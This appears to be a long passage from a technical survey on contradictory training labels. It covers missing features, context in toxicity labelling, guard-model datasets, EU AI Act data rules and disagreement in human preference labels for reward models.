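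If the original labels are correct, we can compare the options using the losses from the medical example in the first section, which are 10 for a missed danger, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for passing a case to a person. Without pressure as an input, the best policy is to pass all 100 alarms to a person, for a total loss of 50. With pressure as an input, a model that calls the high-pressure alarms dangerous and the low-pressure ones safe raises two false alarms and misses two dangers, for a loss of 22. A model trained on the majority labels would call everything safe and miss 40 dangers, for a loss of 400.

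The plant should still be careful with the low-pressure alarms. Two of the 60 were dangerous, which is 3.3%. That is below the 5% at which passing them to a person becomes the better choice, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.4% to 11.5%, so the true rate could be above 5%.

Adding pressure also makes the remaining conflicts easier to investigate. In the confident learning example, no record in the block reached either class threshold, so the count matrix left out all 100. With pressure included, the thresholds would rise to about 0.90 for "dangerous" and 0.93 for "safe", and the model would give high-pressure alarms a 0.95 probability of being dangerous and low-pressure alarms a 0.97 probability of being safe. The method would then flag the two safe labels at high pressure and the two danger labels at low pressure. Reviewers could check these four by hand. Some may be mistakes, and others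 may depend on another missing feature.

### How to test for a missing feature

The most direct test is to have reviewers judge the same cases twice, once with only the model's input and once with the full record.

| With the model's input | With the full record | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers split or cannot tell | They agree with the recorded label | Missing feature | Add the feature and keep the label |
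| They agree on a different label | They agree with the recorded label | Missing feature that reverses the obvious reading | Add the feature and keep the label |
| They agree on a different label | They agree on the same different label | Wrong label | Relabel |
| They split or cannot tell | They agree on a different label | Wrong label and missing feature | Do both |
| They split | They still split | Vague rule, different standards or a fact nobody recorded | Settle the rule or keep the uncertainty |

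The second row is the most dangerous case for a team that reviews only the model's input features, because the reviewers would confidently replace correct labels.

Researchers who study abusive comments have run this test in several ways. In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) had one group label comments with context and another label them without it. Nobody could remember the context when judging a comment without it, but the groups may have different standards. In *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021) used the same pool of workers for both rounds, about three months apart. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021) describes labelling first without context and then with it. That order keeps the context from influencing the first judgement, but reviewers may stick to their first answer.

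Reviewers also have to read the extra material. Pavlopoulos and colleagues noticed that workers tended to ignore the context when given more of the conversation. So the researchers showed them only the previous comment and the discussion's title, and asked whether the previous comment was more toxic than the one being labelled, less toxic or equally toxic.

Another test is whether the conflict depends on the source, time, site or annotator. Suppose two reviewers each labelled 50 randomly assigned alarms from the block, and one marked 35 as dangerous while the other marked 5. Random assignment gave them similar alarms, so the difference almost certainly comes from the reviewers. The team should agree on a standard and relabel.

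If most danger labels come from one site, that site may have more dangerous equipment or more cautious staff. To distinguish these, the team can ask staff from both sites to label the same mixed sample of alarms. If the labels depend on where the alarm occurred, regardless of who judges it, the records are probably missing a fact about the site. If they depend on who judges it, the problem is the labelling standard. Where sites have different written policies, the policy can itself become an input. A sudden change in labels on a particular date could also come from either a new guideline or a change in equipment, such as a new valve.

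Adding the site's name as an input might improve predictions, but it is a poor substitute for measuring the actual cause. Learning that one site is dangerous doesn't help a model at a new site, whereas a pressure reading would still be useful there.

The third test is whether a candidate feature improves predictions on held-out records. Almost any feature appears to help on the training records. Even splitting the alarm block at random into groups of three would cut the minimum number of errors from 40 to about 24. Analysts should train one model with the feature and one without it, then compare their log loss on held-out records. Log loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the recorded label. For a perfect model, it equals the conditional entropy. If pressure matters as much as in the example, adding it should reduce the log loss on new alarms of this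 kind from about 0.97 bits towards 0.24.

It's best to report this result separately for the conflicting cases, because averaging over all 1,000 records would shrink the improvement to about 0.07 bits, and to even less if the conflict were rarer. Analysts who try many candidate features should also confirm the best one on another set of records, since some irrelevant features will seem useful by chance.

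The evidence for relabelling is strongest when reviewers with the full record reject the recorded labels and the conflict depends on who reviewed each alarm rather than on the alarm itself. Failing to find a useful feature is weaker evidence, because the right one may not be among the candidates. Relabelling may still be needed when a new feature improves held-out predictions. In the example with two reviewers, a model given the reviewer's name would predict new labels well, but only by learning each reviewer's habits.

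### Toxic comments without the conversation

Whether a comment is an insult often depends on the comment it answers, but many datasets contain only the reply. Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, give the example of "Keep the hell out", which looks hostile on its own but answers a post asking for the title of "that 'hell out' movie".

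Five new raters judged each of 10,000 comments from Civil Comments together with the comment before it. Civil Comments is a collection from news sites, and its original raters had seen each comment alone. The table compares the results with those of the two earlier tests.

| Study | Comments | Context added | Effect on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues | 250 from Wikipedia discussions | Previous comment and title | 5.2% changed: 9 became toxic and 4 became non-toxic |
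| Xenos and colleagues | 10,000 from news sites | Previous comment | 5.3% of yes-or-no labels changed |
| Menini and colleagues | 8,018 tweets | Earlier tweets in the thread | The share labelled abusive fell from 18% to 10% |

Xenos and colleagues also compared toxicity scores, the share of raters who called a comment toxic. The score fell for 24.3% of comments and rose for 9.6%. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, because different people gave the two sets of ratings. If ten people rate a comment alone, five others rate it in context, and all fifteen have a 5% chance of calling it toxic, the two scores will differ about half the time.

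The pattern is clearer in Menini and colleagues' tweets, where context reduced the number of abusive labels by 42% when one earlier tweet was available, 47% with two to five, and 56% with six or more. In one reply, the writer swore and said they were hanging up, which looked aggressive until workers saw that it was a joke about a phone call mentioned in the previous tweet.

Context can also shift labels in different directions depending on who is the target. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), context moved labels towards "toxic" for posts about Muslims, Black people and women, and towards "non-toxic" for the other groups. A team therefore cannot correct for missing context by making all its labels stricter or all of them more lenient.

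The plant's reviewers could see the pressure when they labelled the alarm block, but the original raters of Civil Comments could not see the previous comment. Adding that comment to the model's input would not explain their disagreements, since it did not influence their ratings. To train a model that judges comments in context, a team needs the previous comment as an input and new labels from people who have read it.

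*Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) argues that adding context as an input can improve predictions but does not change what the label measures. If toxicity depends on how an audience receives a comment, the team also has to redefine the label. In other cases, the data may not contain the necessary context. Annotators for *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024) listened to recordings and discussed difficult ones, but they could not agree on one clip because nothing showed what the speaker meant by "monster".

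### Does the added context help models?

Pavlopoulos and colleagues tried several classifiers and found no evidence that adding the previous comment as input improved them. Xenos and colleagues offer a likely explanation. Adding the previous comment to the input of Perspective, Google's toxicity detector, clearly reduced its error only on comments whose scores had changed by at least 0.2 in context. Such comments were rare, so the benefit disappeared in the overall average.

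Menini and colleagues' classifiers did worse on labels that annotators gave after seeing the context. Their best model had an F1 score of 0.893 when it predicted the labels given without context from the tweet alone, and 0.766 when it predicted the in-context labels from the tweet and the one before it. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) cites this as evidence that adding a lot of context carelessly can do more harm than good. But the comparison changed both the labels and the inputs, so it does not show that context made the model worse. A fair test would compare models that predict the in-context labels with and without the previous tweet.

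The labels given without context were probably easier to predict because they followed swearing closely. The correlation between profanity and an "abusive" label was 0.77 without context and 0.39 with it. A high score on the labels given without context may therefore mean that the classifier had learned the workers' mistakes. If a team removed conflicting labels by relabelling from the text alone, its scores could rise for the same reason.

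How a model receives the context also matters. *Graphically Speaking* (Nouri, Cointet and Clavel, 2025) used about 25,000 Reddit comments whose annotators had read the preceding thread and marked context as critical for a third of the abusive ones. A model that followed the links between replies did better than models that saw only the comment or read the context as one continuous text. More context was not always better, and the model worked best with comments up to three links away, usually about five comments.

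Adding context can also increase a newer language model's error. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) found that Claude Haiku 5.5, an Anthropic model, tends to mistake the word "you" for a sign of toxicity. Replies deeper in a thread use "you" more often, so the model overestimates their toxicity. Compared with the crowd's labels, its estimate of how toxicity changes with depth was too high by 1.29 percentage points per level of reply. Showing the model the previous comment increased this error to 1.59 points.

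The crowd had not seen the previous comments, so their labels are an imperfect standard for this test. But Yue found another sign that models and people use context differently. When raters saw the previous comment, they were 3.36 times as likely to judge a reply toxic if that comment was toxic as if it was not, up from 2.48 times without it. Adding the previous comment lowered this ratio for every language model tested.

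### Crash photographs and chest X-rays

*From Wrecks to Wisdom* (Valach, Diviš and Gruber, 2026) describes a model trained to work out the mechanics of car crashes from photographs of the damaged vehicles. The study used 17,500 cases from a US government database, with up to nine views of each vehicle. Investigators labelled the damage and direction of impact, and reconstruction software estimated the change in speed from the damage and evidence at the scene. The labels could therefore depend on facts that no photograph showed.

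Many of the model's failures fit this explanation. In some cases, the main damage was hidden or missing from the photographs. In others, most of the photographs were close-ups, or the damage looked slight even though the estimated change in speed was substantial. Another photograph might show the missing damage, but cases where the damage looks slight need a different kind of evidence. Valach and colleagues propose adding data about the vehicle, occupants, road and surroundings, but have not yet tested this. Other failures involved rare types of crash, for which more examples might be enough.

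A new input feature can improve predictions even when it adds no information. In one experiment, a model estimated the direction of impact from photographs, with an average error of 25.18° when they were in random order. Sorting them by viewpoint, using labels from the database, reduced the error to 20.10°. A program that worked out the viewpoint from the photographs themselves gave the same result. The viewpoint was already in the images, so sorting by it could not have lowered the Bayes error, but it made the existing information easier to use. Training one model on all the targets together, with some other changes to the training, cut the error further to 14.05°, so a high error can come from a poor model rather than a missing feature.

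The chest X-rays described earlier are a case where relabelling is the right remedy. The radiologists found enlarged hearts that the doctors' reports had left out, so the images evidently showed the enlargement and the labels needed correcting. Adding the reports as an input would make the recorded labels much easier to predict, because the labels came from the reports, but it would not help the model find the enlarged hearts that the reports omitted.

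### When a new feature causes problems

A new feature can leak the label if its value is recorded after the decision. Suppose the plant's records include a field for whether someone called the fire brigade. It might separate the 40 dangerous alarms from the 60 safe ones almost perfectly, but if staff fill it in after the review, it will be empty when the model classifies a new alarm. The held-out test would not reveal this, because the field is already complete in old records. Analysts need to check when each value became available and remove anything recorded after the decision.

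Some useful features may also be available too late or not at all. A car's event data recorder can help establish the change in speed, but its data are often missing or delayed, so Valach and colleagues studied photographs.

Missing readings can bias the data if they are more common under one label. Suppose high pressure destroys the sensor in half of the dangerous alarms and none of the safe ones. If the team keeps only complete records, the alarm block will have 60 safe alarms and 20 dangerous ones, so the share of danger labels will fall from 40% to 25%. Keeping the incomplete records and adding a field for "no reading" would preserve the warning that a broken sensor provides.

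New features also leave fewer records for each combination of feature values. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that adding features reduces aleatoric uncertainty but increases epistemic uncertainty, because the model has more to learn from the same number of records. Five yes-or-no features could divide the alarm block into 32 groups of about three records each. If all three records in a group are safe, the 95% interval for the probability of danger still extends to 71%.

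Adding a feature can also raise uncertainty for some records even when it lowers the average. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small apartment listed for $10 million. Given only its size and price, the predicted chance of a sale is close to zero. Adding the information that it is a penthouse on Park Avenue may bring that chance close to 50%.

In safety work, a rise in label entropy for some cases can be useful. Suppose 2 of 100 similar alarms are dangerous, and both are among the four that occurred during maintenance. Adding a maintenance field raises the entropy for those four from 0.14 bits to 1, while the entropy for the other 96 falls to zero. Predictions for the four alarms become less certain, but plant staff can now identify which alarms to pass to a person.

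### What is a new feature worth?

The pressure example also shows when a reading is worth taking. Adding pressure as an input reduced the total loss for the block of 100 alarms from 50 to 22, or by 0.28 per alarm. A reading is therefore worth taking if measuring adds less than 0.28 to the loss, which is a little over half the loss from passing an alarm to a person. If the plant had to measure pressure for all 1,000 alarms and the other 900 gained nothing, the limit would be 0.028 per reading.

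It can therefore take less effort to collect a feature only where it is likely to matter. Xenos and colleagues trained a model to predict, from a comment alone, whether seeing the previous comment would change how people rated it. The model ranked a context-sensitive comment above another comment about 80% of the time. Moderators could use such a model to decide when to look up the conversation. In the plant, a simple rule could request a pressure reading whenever an alarm's other inputs match the block.

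A team may also have to choose between adding features and collecting more records. Heiss and colleagues suggest first comparing estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. High aleatoric uncertainty favours new features, while high epistemic uncertainty favours more records. They warn that their own estimates were noisy and hard to compare across datasets, so a small trial with the new feature is probably a safer guide.

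Adding a feature is often hardest for old records. If the plant never stored its pressure readings, the 100 alarms in the block cannot be repaired, and at the same rate the plant would need another 1,000 alarms to collect 100 new ones of this kind. Recovering a feature later can also change which cases remain. When Menini and colleagues returned to Twitter to collect the conversations around an older set of tweets, they could retrieve 55% of the non-abusive tweets but only 38% of the abusive ones. Users had probably deleted some of the missing tweets, and Twitter had suspended some accounts. A plant that recovers old pressure logs should check whether the logs are missing more often for dangerous alarms.

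## What should be done with labels that stay in conflict?

Suppose the plant never stored its pressure readings, and a second review of the alarm block ends in the same 60/40 split. The team still has to decide what the model should learn from these 100 records. The team can delete them, give them all the majority label, use soft labels, move them to a third class such as "disputed", or have the model abstain on them.

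### What each option teaches the model

If the team deletes the contradictory records from the training data, the model learns nothing about these alarms. A tenth of the plant's future alarms will still look like them, and the model will classify those by extrapolating from the other 900 records, perhaps with high confidence. Deleting the contradictory records from the test data too can hide this problem. No classifier can have an expected error rate below 4% on test data with the same mix of alarms, but once those records are removed, a model can score 100% and still have no basis for its answer to one in ten of the plant's alarms. A team that deletes such records from the training data should therefore keep them in the test data and report the results on them separately.

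Resolving contradictory labels by majority vote is worse than leaving them alone, because the model learns that the whole block is safe and its output no longer contains any sign of the risk.

A soft label of 0.4 for "dangerous" doesn't change what the model learns about the alarm block, because training on the original labels already leads it to a probability of 0.4. Soft labels make a difference when each input is unique and has several reviews. If 100 different alarms each get three votes for "safe" and two for "dangerous", a majority vote discards all 200 "dangerous" votes, while soft labels keep them. But the share of reviewers who vote "dangerous" may differ from the true risk.

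Adding a third class for disputed cases teaches the model to recognise them but discards the proportion of each label. A block with 40% danger labels and one with 3% could both be labelled "disputed", although plant operators might want to treat them differently.

Abstention can be added after training, by passing on every case whose predicted probabilities are too uncertain. It can also be part of training. In the method of Barnes and Barnes (2021), in *Controlled abstention neural networks for identifying skillful predictions for classification problems*, the model has an extra output for "abstain", and the loss for each record is

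−log(p_label + p_abstain) − α log(1 − p_abstain)

The first term is small if the model puts its probability on the recorded label, on abstaining, or on both. The second term penalises abstaining, and α sets the size of the penalty. In the alarm block, minimising this loss makes "abstain" the most probable output if α is below 0.4, the share of minority labels. With a fixed α, the model abstains when its chance of being wrong exceeds α, whichever kind of mistake it would make. Its decision on whether to abstain would be the same for a block with 10% dangerous alarms as for one with 90%.

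Barnes and Barnes adjust α during training until the model abstains on a chosen share of the data. This suits a plant with a fixed number of reviewers, but it sets the abstention rate by their workload instead of by the risk.

They tested the method on artificial maps of sea temperature in ten classes, after giving some of the maps wrong labels. For comparison, they trained ordinary networks and dropped the least confident predictions afterwards. When both kinds of network answered the same share of cases, the best abstaining network was up to 4.5 percentage points more accurate. But dropping predictions afterwards is simpler, and it lets a team change how it weighs errors against abstentions without retraining the network.

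### When should an alarm go to a person?

If the model outputs a probability of danger, p, the plant can choose the action with the lowest expected cost. Suppose a missed danger costs 20, a false alarm costs 1 and referring an alarm to a person costs 0.5. For the alarm block, p is 0.4:

- Calling the alarm safe costs 0.4 × 20 = 8.
- Calling it dangerous costs 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.
- Referring it costs 0.5.

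Referral has the lowest expected loss, so the alarm goes to a person. In general, referral has a lower expected loss than "safe" if 20p > 0.5, which means p > 0.025, and a lower expected loss than "dangerous" if 1 − p > 0.5, which means p < 0.5. The plant should therefore refer every alarm with a probability of danger between 0.025 and 0.5.

The earlier examples used a penalty of 10 for a missed danger, which put the lower limit at 0.05. With the new penalty, the plant would refer the low-pressure alarms in the previous section, 3.3% of which were dangerous, instead of calling them safe.

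The table applies these costs to all 100 alarms in the block, both for the case where the 40 danger labels are correct and for the case where every alarm was harmless.

| Option | What the plant does | Cost if 40 are dangerous | Cost if all are harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Whatever the model extrapolates | 800 for "safe", 60 for "dangerous" | 0 for "safe", 100 for "dangerous" |
| Majority vote | Calls all of them safe | 800 | 0 |
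| Soft labels with the cost rule | Refers all of them | 50 | 50 |
| Third class | Follows whatever policy it sets for the class | 800 for "safe", 60 for "dangerous", 50 for referral | 0 for "safe", 100 for "dangerous", 50 for referral |
| Trained abstention, with α below 0.4 | Refers all of them | 50 | 50 |

If these are the only two possibilities, majority vote has a lower expected loss than referral only when the team is more than about 94% sure that all the alarms were harmless.

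The case for referral over "dangerous" is much weaker, because referral costs 0.5 and "dangerous" costs 0.6. The referral figure also assumes that the person never misses a danger. If the person misses a share e of the dangerous alarms, referral costs 0.5 + 0.4 × 20 × e, which exceeds 0.6 once e is above 1.25%. A person who sees only the model's inputs will miss a much larger share. The plant should therefore refer these alarms if the person can go and read the pressure gauge, and otherwise call them dangerous.

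### A third class for conflicting policies

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a family of guard models with a third class, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on which application's rules apply. Few examples had that label at first, so the team split the training data into two halves and trained models on each half with different ratios of safe to unsafe examples. The models trained on each half then labelled the other half, and the team marked examples as "controversial" where those labels conflicted.

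The alarm block would probably join this class. A model that counted every danger record twice would train on 80 danger labels and 60 safe ones, learn a 57% probability of danger, and classify the block as dangerous. A model that counted every safe record twice would train on 40 danger labels and 120 safe ones, learn a 25% probability of danger, and classify the block as safe.

With these weights, the two models would conflict whenever the original probability lay between one third and two thirds, whereas the cost rule refers alarms between 0.025 and 0.5. For the conflict range to start at 0.025, one of the models would have to count each danger record 39 times. A third class built this way therefore marks cases near the model's boundary, and a team with unequal costs should not use it as a referral rule without adjusting the weights.

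At test time, a user can count controversial cases as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). The table gives F1 scores for the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, on public sets of English prompts.

| Test set | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| Average of all seven sets | 86.2 | 86.3 |

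The model's predictions are the same in both columns, and only the meaning of "controversial" changes. Loose mode gains about 14 points on ToxicChat and loses about 15 on Aegis, probably because ToxicChat labels most borderline prompts safe while Aegis labels most of them unsafe. Merging the two datasets would give similar prompts opposite labels, even though each dataset's annotators had followed their own rules correctly. A team cannot say which of these labels are wrong until it has chosen a policy.

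The report's headline average of 90.0 uses whichever mode scored better on each test set. With either mode fixed, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, an older guard model. A company that knows its own policy can reasonably choose a mode, but it needs some examples labelled under that policy to choose correctly.

The Qwen team also trained a 4-billion-parameter model with and without the third class. Without it, the model scored 71.1 on ToxicChat and 86.1 on Aegis. With it, the model scored 80.9 and 90.9 in the better mode and 66.2 and 75.3 in the worse one. So the third class helped only when the mode suited the policy.

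Labels conflicted less for AI systems' answers than for prompts. The Qwen team suggests that some datasets label borderline prompts safe because the system may still answer safely, while others label them unsafe to stop the risk before the system answers. If so, part of the conflict comes from different ideas of what a guard model is for.

### Relabelling under one policy

Another approach is to choose one policy and relabel everything under it. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* for GuardZoo, a collection of 32,460 conversations from nine safety datasets. Three language models from different companies labelled each conversation as safe or unsafe and sorted the unsafe ones into 15 categories. All three agreed on both points for 20,133 conversations, and those labels became final. Human annotators decided the other 12,327 using written definitions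 and examples.

GuardZoo has no class for disputed cases, so every conflict ends in a definite label. That is appropriate if the written policy settles the case. If it doesn't, the final label depends on the annotator, and the dataset no longer shows that there was a dispute. Publishing the models' original votes with the final labels would preserve this information.

A single policy also does not guarantee good results on new data. Mo and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard on most of GuardZoo, but held out conversations from ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation. The model's F1 score for unsafe content was 91.3 on data from the same sources as its training data, but only 36.9 on the held-out conversations. Those conversations had also been relabelled under GuardZoo's policy, so conflicting policies alone cannot explain the lower score.

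*DT-Guard* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) combined relabelling with a third class. The researchers started with 1.9 million examples from public sources and had the language model GLM-5.1 label them all. If its label matched the original, they kept the example. If not, they ran the model three more times. When the three runs gave the same new label, experts checked it. When the runs gave different labels, the researchers labelled the example "borderline".

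A split between runs shows this model's uncertainty, which is different from disagreement between people or policies. A model that consistently applies one company's policy will give the same answer every time, even where other companies would decide differently.

The procedure can also create contradictions. Suppose GLM-5.1 labelled alarms from the block as dangerous 40% of the time, independently on each run. It would match about 36 of the 60 safe labels and 16 of the 40 danger labels, and those records would keep their labels. Three further runs would disagree with each other on about 35 of the other 48 records, and those would become "borderline". The block would then contain three labels for identical inputs. Grouping identical inputs first and deciding on one label per group would avoid this.

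"Borderline" examples make up 5.5% of the final training set (44,763 of 811,897). Liu and colleagues sampled the data to reach a target of about 5%, so this share is not an estimate of how common disputes are.

They also deleted the examples where experts rejected the model's unanimous correction. In many of these, the original label was presumably right and GLM-5.1 was consistently wrong. Such examples are valuable because they could teach a new guard model to avoid GLM-5.1's mistakes.

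### Giving the model the policy

If labels conflict because they follow different policies, the policy is a missing feature that a team can add to the input. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) describes how Llama Guard, a family of guard models from Meta, takes a list of hazards as input along with the text it classifies. Users can replace this list, so a prompt labelled "unsafe" under one company's list and "safe" under another's produces two different inputs, and the labels no longer contradict each other.

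For this to work, each training label must be paired with the policy that the annotator actually followed. The training data must also cover several policies and include some prompts whose labels differ between them. If the policy text is always the same, the model can learn to ignore it. A simple test is to keep the prompt fixed, swap the policy, and check whether the answer changes only where the two policies differ.

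GuardZoo's results suggest that existing models do not adapt easily to new definitions. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 had an average F1 score of 3.9 over GuardZoo's 15 categories before further training on GuardZoo, and 68.8 afterward.

Policy text cannot settle every conflict. It would not help with the alarm block if the reviewers had all followed the same rule but lacked the pressure value they needed to apply it.

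### Errors that model annotators share

Agreement between models is good evidence for a label only if the models make different mistakes. Suppose each of GuardZoo's three annotator models mislabels 10% of conversations as safe or unsafe. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong on about 0.1% of the 32,460 conversations, or about 32. If all three made the same mistakes on 2% of the conversations, about 650 wrong labels could pass without a human check.

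Using models from three companies should reduce this risk, but the models may have learned from similar text and similar safety rules. The same problem affected Brodley and Friedl's three classifiers, which all rejected the same correct labels more often than chance would predict. The Qwen team's preliminary labels carry a greater risk because they came from votes between several Qwen models. Those votes had an F1 score above 0.9 on a human-labelled set, but an overall score can hide repeated errors in one rare category.

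If people review only the disputed cases, they will miss errors that all the labelers made. A team should therefore also have people check a random sample of the unanimous labels, with extra samples from rare and severe categories.

Relabeling with a single model can shift a whole dataset in one direction. In *Protect*, Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to relabel data for a commercial guard model. It changed 20.9% of the labels on 48,218 texts, 9,738 from "failed" to "passed" and only 341 from "passed" to "failed". The original labels often relied on keywords, so many of these changes may be right, and the researchers checked samples of them. But a model with a more permissive policy than the original annotators would produce the same pattern.

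The relabelled texts included the test set, so a guard model that had learned Gemini's mistakes would get credit for repeating them. The researchers also turned the texts into synthetic speech and copied the labels, so each mistake could appear again in the audio data.

Da Cruz Filho and colleagues guarded against this by using test labels that did not come from the model that labelled the training data. They trained small classifiers on about 97,000 prompts labelled by Llama Guard 3, then tested both the classifiers and Llama Guard 3 on 6,361 separately labelled prompts, 600 of them harmless. The smallest text-generating classifier wrongly flagged 3.8% of the harmless prompts, compared with 4.8% for Llama Guard 3. The difference is only about six prompts, which is weak evidence that the small model was better. The separate labels matter more, because without them the researchers could not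 have detected Llama Guard 3's mistakes.

### What do data rules require?

The current text of Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires training, validation and test data for high-risk AI systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for their purpose. The article sets no maximum error rate and does not prescribe a method for finding wrong labels. The page's summary leaves out "to the best extent possible", but only the article itself is binding.

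Other requirements in the article bear on conflicting labels. Developers need suitable practices for labelling and cleaning data. They have to state their assumptions about what the data should measure, such as whether "dangerous" means that a fire followed or that a reviewer thought one likely. They have to identify data gaps that prevent compliance, which could include a missing pressure reading, and work out how to address them.

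Two contradictory labels may both be correct, so they are not necessarily errors under these rules. Deleting the alarm block would make the data more consistent but arguably less complete and less representative of the alarms the plant receives. A developer who keeps the conflicting data, explains the likely cause of the conflict and tests the system on those cases seems to have a better argument for compliance than one who deletes the data without a record.

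These requirements do not apply yet. Under a 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include certain biometric systems. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. The amendment did not change the wording on errors, labelling and data gaps.

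Technical standards are supposed to turn such general wording into specific steps. A system that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that the EU has requested and published in its Official Journal, is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, and it covers quality management. The others were still in development, so developers had no harmonised standard for data quality.

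## Are inconsistent human preference labels errors or signs of missing context?

Developers train many AI systems on comparisons, in which a person reads a prompt and two answers and records which answer is better. Suppose 100 people compare the same two answers, and 60 choose A while 40 choose B. Like the alarm block, this is one input with contradictory labels, and nothing in the record explains the split. The 40 people may have made a mistake or had no real opinion, or B may suit them better.

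### How comparisons become scores

A reward model gives every answer a score, r, and developers then train the AI system to produce answers with high scores. The usual way to learn the scores is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A is preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. As with the alarm block, training moves this probability, P, towards the share of recorded labels that favour A. For the 60/40 pair, P is therefore 0.6, so A leads by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

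The formula gives each answer one score for everybody and treats all remaining variation as chance. It therefore doesn't distinguish between two people who choose differently and one person who chooses A on Monday and B on Friday. If 60 people firmly prefer A and 40 firmly prefer B, the scores are the same as if every person had a 60% chance of choosing A.

The next stage of training can turn a small lead into a nearly fixed choice. It rewards the language model for high-scoring answers and penalises it for moving away from its original behaviour, with a number β setting the size of the penalty. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) sets out a solution in which each answer's new probability is proportional to its original probability times e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score. If the model originally gave A and B equally often and β is 0.1, a lead of 0.41 multiplies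 the odds of A by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. The trained model gives A about 98% of the time, although 40% of people preferred B.

### Disagreement between people

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people disagree in two datasets whose prompts came mainly from real users. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the difference between an annotator's two scores gives the preference. The researchers counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, leaving out pairs with only ties and slight preferences. They found that 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one answer while others significantly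 preferred the other.

These shares do not rule out ordinary mistakes. Suppose four annotators share the same preference, but each independently picks the wrong answer 10% of the time. They will then disagree on about 34% of pairs. Reading the pairs to see what people disagreed about gives better evidence.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
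| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt that leaves the task unclear | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |

A disagreement can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt influenced over 75% of the disagreements. The researchers assigned the causes themselves, first for 100 pairs per dataset and then for 50 new ones. Three of them coded the new pairs independently, and their agreement was only moderate (0.59 and 0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect). With samples this small, a share of 38% could easily be wrong by 10 percentage points.

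Many of these disagreements seem to come from missing context. One user asked what "Schrodinger's cat" meant, and the two answers assumed different levels of physics knowledge. Either could be better, depending on what the user already knew. Another prompt asked the AI to pretend to be a database server. One answer described a server and the other started acting as one, and it was unclear from the prompt which the user wanted.

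Zhang and colleagues then tested whether reward models distinguish contested pairs from those on which annotators agree. They trained several from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta language model, and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. One predicted HelpSteer2's average scores. The gap between its scores for the two responses averaged 1.57 when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 when they agreed on a tie. When each response was significantly preferred by some annotators, the gap was 1.34, closer to a clear win than to a tie.

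The reward gap, which should be smaller for contested pairs, did not separate them from agreed pairs better than chance in any of the standard reward models (AUC 0.40 to 0.49, where 0.5 is chance). Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority label did not help. It mainly made the Bradley-Terry model less confident, including about pairs on which people agreed.

Language models that judge answers have the same weakness of picking a winner even when people disagree. On MultiPref, one such judge picked a winner for 73.8% of the pairs people disagreed on and 73.1% of the pairs they agreed on. When people disagreed about whether the AI should refuse a request, the judge chose the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. If a developer's policy is to refuse such requests, a model that follows the policy would therefore score worse.

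### One person, two answers

Differences between people cannot explain why one person gives the same answer two different scores. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for such cases in PRISM, where people score chatbots' answers, and PluriHarms, where they score how harmful a prompt is, both on scales that run to 100. They compared the same person's ratings of similar prompts and counted a difference of at least 15 points as inconsistent. They found 136 inconsistencies among 683 pairs of ratings in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 among 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

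Both rates include many differences that may be reasonable. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 cases involved identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers. In the other 71, the person was rating two different texts, and one may have been better. An appendix reports inconsistencies in 54.9% of 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold, and that larger set probably also includes many pairs of different answers to the same prompt.

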